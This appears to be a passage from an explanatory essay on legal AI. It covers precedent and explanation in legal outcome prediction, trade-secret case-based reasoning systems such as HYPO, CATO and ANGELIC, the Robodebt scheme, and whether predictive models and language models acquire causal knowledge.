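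Lawyers also justify decisions by citing earlier cases. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, investigated whether networks depend on the same precedents as judges. The direct method would be to remove one training case, retrain the network and see how its predictions change. With about 8,000 training cases, this would take far too long. They instead estimated how the network's error on a new case z′ would change if a training case z counted slightly more:

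influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the error on a case, ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases that error fastest, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Roughly, a training case has a strong influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that substantially changes the error on the new case.

The highest correlation between influence and precedent was 0.18, for all earlier cases in which applicants had won under the same articles. For the precedents that judges cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. Judges also *distinguish* precedents, which means explaining why an earlier case that looks similar should not decide the present one. Correlations with distinguished cases were close to zero and sometimes negative. The networks that predicted outcomes best did not match the judges' use of precedent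 any better.

The correlation of 0.013 is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because citations are rare. The researchers counted about 2,000 citations of successful claims that the judges followed, compared with more than 640,000 pairs of cases with the same articles and the same result. If a share p of all pairs are citations, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of at most √(3p(1 − p)), which is less than 0.1 here. Rarity explains the result for distinguished cases less well, because the correlation was also near zero when the researchers included every earlier case with the same articles and the opposite result.

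All these experiments used networks related to BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Larger models might do better on the same tests.

### What highlighting explains

Developers often present a prediction with the passages that contributed most to it. In the linear program of 2016, a phrase's contribution is its weight multiplied by its frequency. Neural networks need a more elaborate method, such as *integrated gradients*, which moves from a blank text to the real one in small steps and adds up how much each word changes the output. These contributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the real and blank texts.

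Researchers can test whether the highlighted passages account for a network's prediction by changing the input. Suppose the network calculates a 0.90 probability of a violation. If the probability drops to 0.40 when they delete the highlighted passages, and is still 0.85 when they keep only those passages, the passages account for most of the prediction.

These checks are interventions, like changing only a claimant's age in the welfare experiments, and they give a definite answer to the but-for test. In the altered cases, the network would have predicted a violation but for the word "represented".

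The checks have limits. A text full of gaps is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change partly for that reason. Namazov and colleagues also found that different checks gave conflicting results about which highlighting method was better.

Namazov and colleagues then compared highlighting with lawyers' reasons. One legal expert read the facts of ten cases that had ended in violations and selected the passages that supported this result. Two programs extracted passages from the same cases to explain a network's predictions. A second expert, who saw only the extracted passages, judged that one program's passages neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one in nine of the ten cases. The expert judged the same of the other program's passages in seven cases.

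When the researchers tested the better program's passages by deleting them or keeping only them, it scored 0.78 for deletion and 0.61 for keeping, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for random highlighting. The passages thus showed fairly well what the network relied on, but they still failed as legal reasons. Many extracts were unreadable fragments, such as stray dates or nouns without verbs, while the first expert had chosen whole paragraphs. This may be partly due to the extraction methods, and the sample was small, with ten cases and one assessor.

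Staliūnaitė and colleagues similarly compared the highlighted paragraphs with those the Court had referred to in its reasoning, and the correlation never exceeded 0.1 in either direction. In one custody dispute, the network correctly predicted that the father had received a fair trial. One method highlighted a paragraph saying that he had failed to submit the required documents, which fits the prediction. Another highlighted a paragraph about how pleased his daughter had been to see him, which if anything supports his complaint.

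Even perfect highlighting would explain only the program's output. Inserting "represented" changes that output, but it would not have changed the Court's ruling. The Court drafts inadmissible cases in a different format, so the program's output depends on wording that the decision itself affected. To find out what influences judges, researchers have to change what the judges read.

### Holmes's defence of prediction

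Oliver Wendell Holmes would probably not have minded that a program's reasons differ from a judge's. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he described the law as a prophecy of what courts will do, and he looked at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what they will do to him. Such a man needs an accurate forecast, whatever it is based on.

Holmes also doubted that the reasons in judges' opinions decide cases. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), he wrote that a decision depends on a judgment or intuition "more subtle than any articulate major premise". Lawyers now call such an unstated assumption an "inarticulate major premise". If Holmes was right, the tests of legal grounding may have used the wrong standard. A court also writes its reasons after reaching a view, and may choose the facts and precedents that best support that view. A program that relies on other facts could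 be closer to what influenced the judges.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found evidence for this in an experiment published in 2016. They gave about 30 US federal judges different versions of the papers for an appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the rulings, but the facts about the defendant had a large one. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not those facts.

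One experiment with so few judges shows that an opinion can leave out what influenced the ruling, but not how often this happens. Opinions are therefore less reliable as evidence of what caused a ruling. This does not make sympathy a good legal reason, and a judge who discovered that she had ruled for a defendant because she liked him would have grounds to reconsider.

The identity of the judge is another example. A lawyer would want to know whether it affects the result, but a judge could not cite it to justify a ruling. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested whether it has an effect by using machine learning on 18,937 French rulings about where children should live.

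Holmes's theory also doesn't justify the programs trained on judgments. The Strasbourg judges do not use paragraph numbers as an unstated premise, and a client cannot use a forecast that depends on a document the Court has not yet written.

A change in the law is a harder test for the theory. In 1986, 1990 and 1998 the Court held that the United Kingdom had not violated Article 8 by refusing to give full legal recognition to transsexual people's new gender. In *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), it unanimously held the opposite. A program trained on the results of the earlier British cases would have predicted another win for the government.

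A good lawyer might have seen the change coming. The government had won by 12 votes to 3, then by 10 to 8 and 11 to 9, and the Court had said that the issue should be kept under review as science and society changed. The opinions therefore contained information about the future that the results did not. Holmes could have accepted this and advised the lawyer to read the opinions to improve her forecast. But to use them this way, she has to understand what the judges count as a good reason and when it would stop supporting the old rule, so she needs a normative model even if she only wants a prediction.

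The theory fails to explain how the judges themselves decide. Suppose the judges in *Goodwin* had resolved to follow a program that predicted their ruling. Whether the program answered "violation" or "no violation", they would have ruled that way and made the prediction correct. Its accuracy therefore could not have helped them choose between the two rulings.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related objection in *The Concept of Law* (1961). When a judge punishes someone for breaking a rule, she treats the rule as her reason for punishing him, not as a prediction that she will punish him. A judge in a lower court can partly avoid the problem by predicting what an appeal court would do, but the highest court has no higher court to predict. Medvedeva and colleagues, who build forecasting programs, oppose using these programs to decide cases, partly because they cannot deal with new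 legal developments.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can read the papers in a case and write an opinion without being trained on the court's past results. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The precedent strongly affected its rulings, but the sympathetic description of the defendant did not. Spamann and Klöhn had found the reverse for the human judges. Prompts designed to make the model behave more like those judges failed.

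The defendant's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, which made it worse at reproducing the judges' rulings but better at applying the law. Its tendency to follow the precedent is harder to score, because the precedent was weak and lawyers could reasonably disagree about how much weight it deserved.

Language models seem less dependable at assessing legal reasons, though this evidence comes from only three open-weight models from 2024. Namazov and colleagues gave them the second expert's task of deciding whether extracted passages supported a violation and were enough to establish one. The best model's agreement with the expert was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test used only 30 sets of passages, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71.

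## Trade-secret cases decided with models built by people

The Strasbourg programs had to find their own patterns in the text of judgments. In an older line of research, people supply the legal considerations. They list the facts that favour each side, link them to the issues a court must decide, and use precedents to settle conflicts. Most of this work concerns American trade-secret law, which protects valuable confidential information, such as a recipe or design, from people who obtain it dishonestly or use it in breach of confidence.

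### From HYPO to ANGELIC

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built the first influential program of this kind, HYPO, in the 1980s. It described 33 cases by 13 *dimensions*, which are aspects of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. HYPO produced arguments instead of verdicts. It cited the most similar precedent for one side, listed counterexamples and differences between that precedent and the new case for the other side, and then gave the first side's reply.

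Ashley and Vincent Aleven designed its successor, CATO, to teach law students how to argue from precedents. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 *factors*, 13 for each side, which are simply present or absent in a case. It also grouped the factors under legal issues. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley then built a program that predicts verdicts, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), by adding rules that combine the issues:

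- The plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it.
- Information is a trade secret if it is valuable and its owner took care to keep it secret.
- A defendant misappropriates information by getting it through improper means, or by using it in breach of a confidential relationship.

When factors conflict within an issue, IBP searches for precedents that had the same conflict. In ANGELIC, a method that University of Liverpool researchers developed in the 2010s, people resolve these conflicts in advance by writing an ordered list of rules into the program.

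### The recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade

In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama restaurant owner, Tony Mason, sued the whiskey company over his recipe for a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, list five of CATO's factors in the case. They create a conflict on two issues:

| Issue | For Mason | For the distillery |
|---|---|---|
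| Was the recipe valuable? | He took security measures, and the drink was unique | Others could work out the recipe from the drink |
| Was there a confidential relationship? | The distillery knew the recipe was confidential | Mason disclosed it in negotiations |

The model lists nothing in the distillery's favour on whether Mason kept the recipe secret or whether the distillery used it, so it decides both points for Mason.

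Precedents on the confidential relationship had different outcomes. In *Sandlin v. Johnson* (1945), the plaintiff disclosed information in negotiations and lost. In *Laser Industries v. Eder Instrument* (1983), the plaintiff also disclosed information in negotiations, but the defendant knew it was confidential, and the plaintiff won. The distillery also knew, so the model follows *Laser Industries*. On the issue of value, a company with a unique tool won *K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool* (1958) even though others could reverse-engineer the tool. The model therefore decides both issues and the case for Mason, who also won in court.

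ANGELIC's program prints a line for each conclusion it reaches, ending with "find for plaintiff", and marks default assumptions with the words "accepted that". *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) proposed a shorter explanation that covers only the contested issues. For the second issue in *Mason*, it gives the question of whether there was notice of confidentiality, the rule that the defendant's knowledge outweighs disclosure in negotiations, the precedent *Laser Industries*, the two facts that make the rule apply, and the conclusion. A reader who does not see why the conclusion matters can type "So?" and learn that it establishes a confidential relationship.

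### How well the models predict

Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with several other programs. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, gives these results for 186 decided cases:

| Program | Correct | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 |
| HYPO, adapted to predict | 127 | 9 | 50 |

Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that learns how often each factor accompanies a win and combines the factors as if they were independent. It was right in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for IBP. Another statistical program, which learned rules from the cases, was right in 88 per cent. Brüninghaus and Ashley report that IBP's advantage over the learning programs was statistically significant.

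All these programs worked from factors that people had already identified. Naive Bayes came within nine cases of IBP without a model of legal issues, which suggests that much of the useful legal knowledge was in the choice of factors. The analysts took the factors from judges' opinions, so the results may have the same leakage as the Strasbourg predictions.

The first ANGELIC program for trade secrets did worse than IBP. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) reports that it decided 25 of 32 cases correctly. All seven errors were in cases that the plaintiff had won, including Mason's. In five of the seven, others could have reverse-engineered the product, and a rule in the program made the plaintiff lose whenever that was possible. Because the program printed its steps, its designers could trace the errors to that rule. A revised version got 31 of the 32 right,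 but this is weak evidence of how it would do on new cases, because the designers had used the same 32 to find the faults.

In VJAP, people supply the arguments and the values behind trade-secret law, and the program learns from past cases how much weight to give each. *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* reports that VJAP predicted outcomes about as well as common machine-learning methods on a limited set of cases.

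### Changing the facts and the rules

With an explicit model, anyone can delete a fact and see whether the result changes. Under Bench-Capon's 2021 rules, Mason loses if the distillery did not know that the recipe was confidential, so the distillery's knowledge is a but-for cause of the model's verdict. Deleting either the security measures or the drink's uniqueness makes no difference, because the other is enough to show that the recipe was valuable. As with the two fires that merged before reaching the house, neither fact is a but-for cause by itself, but deleting both makes Mason lose.

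Whether deleting a single fact changes the predicted winner depends on how the analyst describes the case. In *Boeing v. Sierracin* (1987), the aircraft manufacturer sued a supplier that had gone on making cockpit windows from Boeing's confidential drawings. In Bench-Capon's 2021 description, Boeing loses if we delete either the restrictions it had placed on outsiders who saw the drawings or Sierracin's knowledge that the drawings were confidential. The 2016 program used a fuller description, which added Boeing's security measures, Sierracin's promise not to disclose the information and its use of restricted materials. Under that description, Boeing still wins whichever single fact we delete. Both descriptions give the correct verdict, so we can't tell from the verdict which is better.

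Users can also change a rule. Suppose a legislature decided that nothing a competitor could reverse-engineer counts as a trade secret. No court has applied this rule, so no table of past outcomes contains an example of it. The first ANGELIC program had in effect adopted it by mistake, and its errors show that five of the 22 plaintiffs who won would have lost under this rule. *Accommodating Change*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes how to revise an ANGELIC model when courts change the law.

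This calculation shows what the new rule implies for the old facts. It does not predict what would happen after the legislature adopted the rule, because companies might guard their products differently or settle more of their disputes. Predicting that would require a causal model of how companies and their lawyers behave.

### When a precedent binds a later court

The philosopher John Horty gave two precise accounts of when a precedent forces a court to decide a new case the same way. Let W be the factors that favoured the winner of the precedent and L those that favoured the loser. Let W′ and L′ be the factors for the same two sides in the new case. In the *result model*, the precedent binds the court if

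W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

The new case must have everything that helped the earlier winner and nothing new that helps the other side. In the *reason model*, the court in the earlier case relied on a reason R, which may be only some of the factors in W, and the precedent binds if

R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

As *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains, the result model is the special case in which R includes all of W.

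Mason's case can serve as a precedent on the single issue of whether the information was valuable. Mason had taken security measures and had a unique product, and these outweighed the fact that others could work out the recipe. In a new case, which Bench-Capon calls *Bribed*, the plaintiff has also taken security measures and others could also work out the secret, but the plaintiff has no unique product.

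Under the result model, Mason's case does not bind the court, because the new plaintiff lacks a unique product. Under the reason model, whether it binds the court depends on why Mason won. If he won because of his security measures, the new plaintiff must win this issue too. If he won because the drink was unique, the court is free to decide either way.

The court's opinion can settle why Mason won, which the outcome alone cannot. The court accepted that others might duplicate the recipe, but said the law requires only "a substantial element of secrecy", and the passage does not mention uniqueness. Bench-Capon therefore concludes that Mason won because of the security measures. On that reading, the model that relied on the unique tool in *K & G* reached the right verdict for a reason the court did not give.

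Comparing whole cases makes it easy to distinguish a precedent. In Mason's case, the distillery could distinguish *K & G* because the plaintiff there had not disclosed anything in negotiations, and *Laser Industries* because nobody there could have reverse-engineered the product. Yet together the two precedents resolve every conflict in Mason's case. Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose applying precedents one issue at a time, so that *K & G* governs value and *Laser Industries* governs the confidential relationship.

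Dividing a case into issues, rather than treating it as a whole, makes a large practical difference. CATO's 26 factors can combine in about 67 million ways, but in Bench-Capon's model at most five considerations bear directly on any one question. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle all the conflicts. IBP, which works by issue, made a prediction in 99.5 per cent of cases, compared with 73.1 per cent for a program that compared whole cases.

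Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one trade-secret precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and another requires one for the defendant. It proposes resolving such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts.

### The 2025 dispute over factor hierarchies

In a *hierarchical* model, precedents apply at several levels. Some determine whether basic facts establish an intermediate conclusion, for example that the owner protected the secret, and others determine what follows from that conclusion. Bench-Capon objected that some facts establish the same conclusion more strongly than others, and that these models ignore the difference.

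Suppose a company kept a design in a guarded laboratory, and a court held that this protection outweighed the company's disclosures to a customer. Suppose also that a company in a later case only stamped its files "confidential". If a model records only that both companies protected their secrets, the precedent will also bind the court in the later case, even though the protection was weaker.

In *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) replied that Bench-Capon seems to treat the intermediate conclusion as a matter of degree in some of his examples. They argue that a version of the model that uses dimensions, which van Woerkom had already developed, avoids the criticism in those examples. This version would record how well each company had protected its secret, and the precedent would bind only in cases with protection at least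 as strong.

The reply answers the logical objection, but it requires more work from the people who build the model. They have to rank a guarded laboratory above a stamp and decide whether it ranks above or below a signed promise of secrecy. CATO had replaced dimensions with factors partly to keep such questions out of the program.

### What it costs to build a model

Analysts read and coded 148 cases for CATO and almost 40 more for IBP. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* describes an earlier attempt to turn a British welfare statute into rules, which took two people several months and gave unsatisfactory results. According to the paper, building such a program is worthwhile only once the law in an area has settled. Some law firms find it worthwhile. In *Noise Induced Hearing Loss*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues describe a full-scale ANGELIC application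 for a British firm that handles claims about deafness caused by noise.

A model also cannot account for considerations that its builders left out. HYPO had no dimension for a unique product, reverse engineering or the defendant's knowledge that information was confidential. Of the five factors in Mason's case, it could have represented only his security measures and his disclosure in negotiations. The CATO researchers added the missing factors after reading more cases, and new cases may require others. People must also judge whether a factor applies, such as whether security measures were good enough to count, and legal terms often leave this open.

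If a rule is wrong, the program repeats the error every time it applies the rule. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, such an error affected hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total. When people did not supply payslips or other details, the program divided that total by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

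Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The program averaged her income over the year, which assigned her 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights, and calculated that she had been overpaid and owed the government money. The average is correct for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

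In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared, with the government's agreement, that averaging could not establish that one recipient, Deanna Amato, owed a debt. The government then abandoned the practice and repaid the money it had collected. In 2021, in a class action, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

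Lawyers could attack the scheme as a whole because it rested on one simple rule, "divide by 26", which they only had to compare with a statute that referred to fortnightly income. If a neural network trained on past debt decisions had made the same mistake, its weights would not have contained a sentence to compare with the statute. A lawyer who suspected that timing was the problem could still have tested the network on pairs of people who earned the same amount in a year but at different times, or shown that there was no evidence for a particular debt.

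Iatrou argues in *A normative model of explanation for binary classification legal AI* that people must be able to object to a legal program's output, and that rule-based programs can give the kind of explanation this requires but machine learning cannot. Robodebt only partly supports the point about rules. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the scheme ran for years, and many recipients did not understand how the program had calculated their debts. A readable rule protects people only if someone outside the government can read it and get a court to decide whether it is lawful.

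### Programs that find the factors themselves

If a program could find the factors in a text, people would no longer have to code every case by hand. In the 2000s, Brüninghaus and Ashley tried this with SMILE, a program that identified factors in summaries of trade-secret cases and passed them to IBP. Bench-Capon reports that the two programs together were close to 70 per cent accurate, far below IBP's accuracy with factors chosen by people.

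In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (2025), Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues used newer language networks and also let a program learn the rules. They had a language model write a story for each of the artificial welfare claims and Dutch tort cases on which Steging and colleagues had tested neural networks. They trained networks related to BERT on 3,000 stories to recover the facts. A second program learned explicit rules, with exceptions, that fit the outcomes of 1,000 more cases.

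On the tort cases, the best networks extracted the facts with an average F-score of about 0.83, and the combined program predicted the verdicts with one of about 0.81. The combined program did better than lightly trained networks that predicted the verdict directly, but slightly worse than fully trained ones. The rule-learning program did much better when it was given the correct facts, so most of the errors came from extracting the facts from the stories. Today's much stronger language models might avoid many of these errors.

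The learned rules were explicit but often hard to follow, with many exceptions and up to eight conditions in a single rule. A short example in the paper includes a rule that makes a person pay for damage unless his act caused it. A lawyer reading this rule can see at once that it is backwards, but could not spot the same error by looking at a network's weights.

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, used a fixed procedure to combine cases. In their invented credit-card applications, one applicant with a short credit history was rejected. Another with a short history and a low income was approved because she also had a stable job. A new applicant has a short history and a good relationship with the bank. The procedure excludes the approved case, because the new applicant does not share all its factors, and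 rejects the new application based on the first case.

A language model reads each past case, decides whether it is relevant to the new one, and picks out the factors they share. The procedure then works out the result. The researchers compared this combination with giving a language model all the cases in a single prompt. The combination did better only when the new case had many factors, and did worse when it had few.

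The correct answer in this test was whatever the procedure would have produced if every factor had been identified correctly. The experiment therefore measured how closely each method followed the procedure, not whether a bank or a court ought to decide that way.

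## Whether models trained to predict acquire causal knowledge

The builders of the trade-secret programs wrote down the legal considerations themselves. Pearl argued in 2018 that people must supply causal models too, because a system that learns only associations cannot answer "what if" or "why" questions. Researchers have since proved that any system that performs well enough when circumstances change must have learned a causal model. Language models also answer many causal questions correctly, although they are trained mostly to predict text.

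### Pearl's argument

Pearl argued that information on one of his three levels is not enough to answer questions on the next level up, a claim that the causal hierarchy theorem later made precise. He also held that machine learning used almost entirely statistical information, because systems tuned their parameters to a stream of observations. He concluded that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes.

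Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting, because it also tries to avoid fitting the data too closely. Pearl answered that the training objective makes no difference, because a system that optimises any property of the observed data "while making no reference to the world outside the data" learns only associations. He added that more data of the same kind will not help. His argument did not rule out causal learning by systems that experiment, as children do when they play with things to see what happens.

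Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, calculated how much information about causes observations can leave out. One of the paper's constructions works like an office in which a director, ten managers and ten clerks each approve or refuse the day's claims. The managers copy the director. Each clerk approves only if the director and all the managers he answers to approve. Everyone approves on half of all days and refuses on the other half, no matter which managers each clerk answers to.

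There are 100 possible links between managers and clerks, so 2¹⁰⁰ different offices would produce the same records. If all of them are equally likely, a program that sees only the records can do no better than pick one at random. We could find every link with ten experiments. In each, we would order a different manager to refuse and see which clerks also refuse on days when the director approves.

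### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, took the opposite approach and asked what a system must know if it already makes good decisions when circumstances change. They define an *agent* as anything that makes decisions based on some information, including a program that labels pictures. A *utility function* gives the value of each decision in each situation. *Regret* is the expected utility the agent loses by not making the best decision.

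They considered changes called *local interventions*, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at one value. An intervention can also be a mixture that makes one change with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot retrain.

They proved that for almost all decision problems, if an agent chooses optimally under every such change, its choices reveal the causal diagram of all the variables that affect utility, along with the diagram's probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, its choices reveal an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak arrows may be missing.

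An invented example with two variables shows how the proof works. In an advice centre's records, clients in debt are depressed more often than other clients. Debt may cause depression, or depression may cause debt, and the records are consistent with both. A program decides whether to book a counsellor for each client. A booking scores 3 points if the client is depressed on the day and −1 if not, and no booking scores 0. The program should therefore book whenever the probability of depression is above one quarter.

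Let p be the probability that a client would be depressed if nobody had debts, P(depressed|do(no debt)). To find out what value of p the program's choices imply, we tell it about a mixed group of clients. A charity has cancelled the debts of a share q of them, and some event has made all the others depressed. The program does not know which clients are which, so its expected score from booking is

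q[3p − (1 − p)] + (1 − q) × 3

The program should book when q is small. The score falls as q rises and reaches zero at q = 3/[4(1 − p)]. If we try many values of q and the program stops booking at q = 5/6, then p = 0.10.

Next we ask about a group in which a share q of clients have been put into debt and some event has cured all the others of depression. If the program starts booking at q = 5/8, a similar calculation puts the probability of depression for people in debt at 0.40. The program therefore treats debt as a cause that raises the risk of depression from 10 to 40 per cent. If it had treated debt only as a result of depression, both calculations would have given the same figure.

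The full proof repeats this for any number of variables, starting with those that affect utility directly and working back along the causal chains. Richens and Everitt also ran the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables, and the recovered models became more accurate as regret fell. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. Choices would not depend on such a variable, so they could not reveal it.

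The theorem is compatible with Pearl's argument, because it does not imply that any particular training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn to cope with all these changes. A program trained only on the advice centre's records might predict depression very well and still make the wrong bookings after the charity cancelled everyone's debts.

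### Changed facts and changed values

The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment. Booking a counsellor does not change whether the client is depressed on the day, but a prescription or a prison sentence is meant to change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

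We also assumed that the utility function is known and stays the same. We needed the scores of 3 and −1 to work out p. If a useful booking scored 2, a program that stopped booking at 5/6 would be treating p as 0.20 instead of 0.10. Someone who does not know the utility function therefore cannot tell from this choice what the program has learned about debt.

The set of variables must also stay the same. The theorem therefore covers changes in the facts, but not changes in values or in the concepts used to describe a case. A program could respond perfectly to the cancelled debts and still have no basis for deciding whether parents should get counselling first. When the High Court of Australia overruled *Cook v Cook*, it changed the standard of care for learner drivers but not how they drive or crash, so the theorem does not cover that change.

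A sequel deals with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

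√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of up to 201 steps. The method is again to offer the agent a choice between two aims and see which it pursues. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, this method recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

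Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. Neither theorem therefore applies to a program that gives one verdict per case and is tested only on ordinary cases. They also found that an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with a changed environment. For example, it can plan well without knowing which of two simultaneous events caused the other. The goals vary in this theorem, but someone still gives them to the agent, so the theorem does not show how an agent could work out which goals are worth pursuing.

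### What text contains that case records do not

The text that language models are trained to predict can include the results of interventions, causal assumptions and counterfactual arguments. A hospital table that records only that a patient took a drug and died contains none of these. But a medical journal may report that patients randomly assigned to take the drug survived less often than those who were not, a textbook may state that the drug raises blood pressure, and a judge may argue that the patient would have lived without it.

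*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) described a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that text may state the causal assumptions that other data lack. For example, someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and making assumptions about the errors, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Similarly, a language model can answer Pearl's question about banning cigarettes by drawing on what people have written about smoking bans and tobacco taxes.

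Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they act and receive a score for the result. A model that changes one line of a computer program and runs it again has carried out an intervention. This gives the model experimental evidence about things it can act on, such as code. To learn whether longer prison sentences reduce reoffending, it would need evidence from a suitable study.

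A system may learn how to experiment by watching others. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes networks that learned by imitating an expert, who first experimented to find out what affected what and then used the results. When the networks then acted for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Explanations helped language models do the same.

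The networks learned the strategy from observation, but they still had to experiment to discover the new causal links, as Pearl would expect. The researchers did not claim that observing is as good as experimenting, and they left open whether the result would hold in more complex environments.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues did not think the loophole gives language models causal understanding. They conjectured that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and repeating it reduced the training error. On this view, language models are "causal parrots" that will repeat a false causal claim as readily as a true one if the false one is common enough in the text.

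Researchers tested models available in 2022 with 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45 per cent right, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75 per cent. When given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got them all right. The later GPT-4 answered them all correctly without examples, but the researchers suspected that its training data had included the questions, because they had already published an earlier version of their paper.

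They also asked about causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got all six questions wrong and GPT-4 got all six right. GPT-4 is unlikely to have been repeating facts about invented things, so it probably applied a general rule for combining causal claims. This counts against the strict version of the conjecture. GPT-4 may have learned the rule from text, but students also learn such rules from text.

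Repeating what others have found is not always a weakness, since most jurors who believe that smoking causes cancer have never seen the data. But a court asks what would otherwise have happened to a particular patient, and no textbook contains the answer. To answer, a model has to combine general causal knowledge with the evidence in the case.

### Tests with correlations and causal diagrams

Some tests measure whether models can reason about causes without familiar facts to rely on. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables with names like A, B and C. In each question, the model is told which variables are correlated and that there are no hidden variables, and has to judge whether a causal claim follows.

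Suppose A and B are unrelated but each correlates with C. Then A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would either make A and B correlate or leave one of them unrelated to C. Now suppose A and B correlate, but not among cases with the same value of C. The influence could run from A through C to B, from B through C to A, or from C to both, so A does not necessarily cause C. The correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every diagram that fits the correlations.

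All 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 performed close to chance. Further training on the questions helped, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the sentences. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that models of the time also did worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, including arithmetic.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, then led five models through a standard algorithm for finding causal diagrams, one question at a time. All five improved, and the results held when variables were renamed or the text was paraphrased. The models could carry out the procedure once people had supplied it.

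Another test, CLadder, supplies the causal diagram. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), CLadder's designers generated 10,000 questions from causal diagrams, covering all three of Pearl's levels, and used a program to calculate the answers. A typical question describes a diagram in words, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Some questions contradict real-world knowledge or use randomly generated variables, so that models cannot rely on memory (*CRAwDAD*, 2025).

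Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same software. They compared language models with a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It saw only superficial features of each question, such as its length, which of two probabilities was larger, and whether it contained the word "increase". The last column gives the scores on questions that state exact rules instead of probabilities and ask what would have happened if something had been different:

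| Program | All questions, per cent correct | Counterfactuals with exact rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 84.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 |

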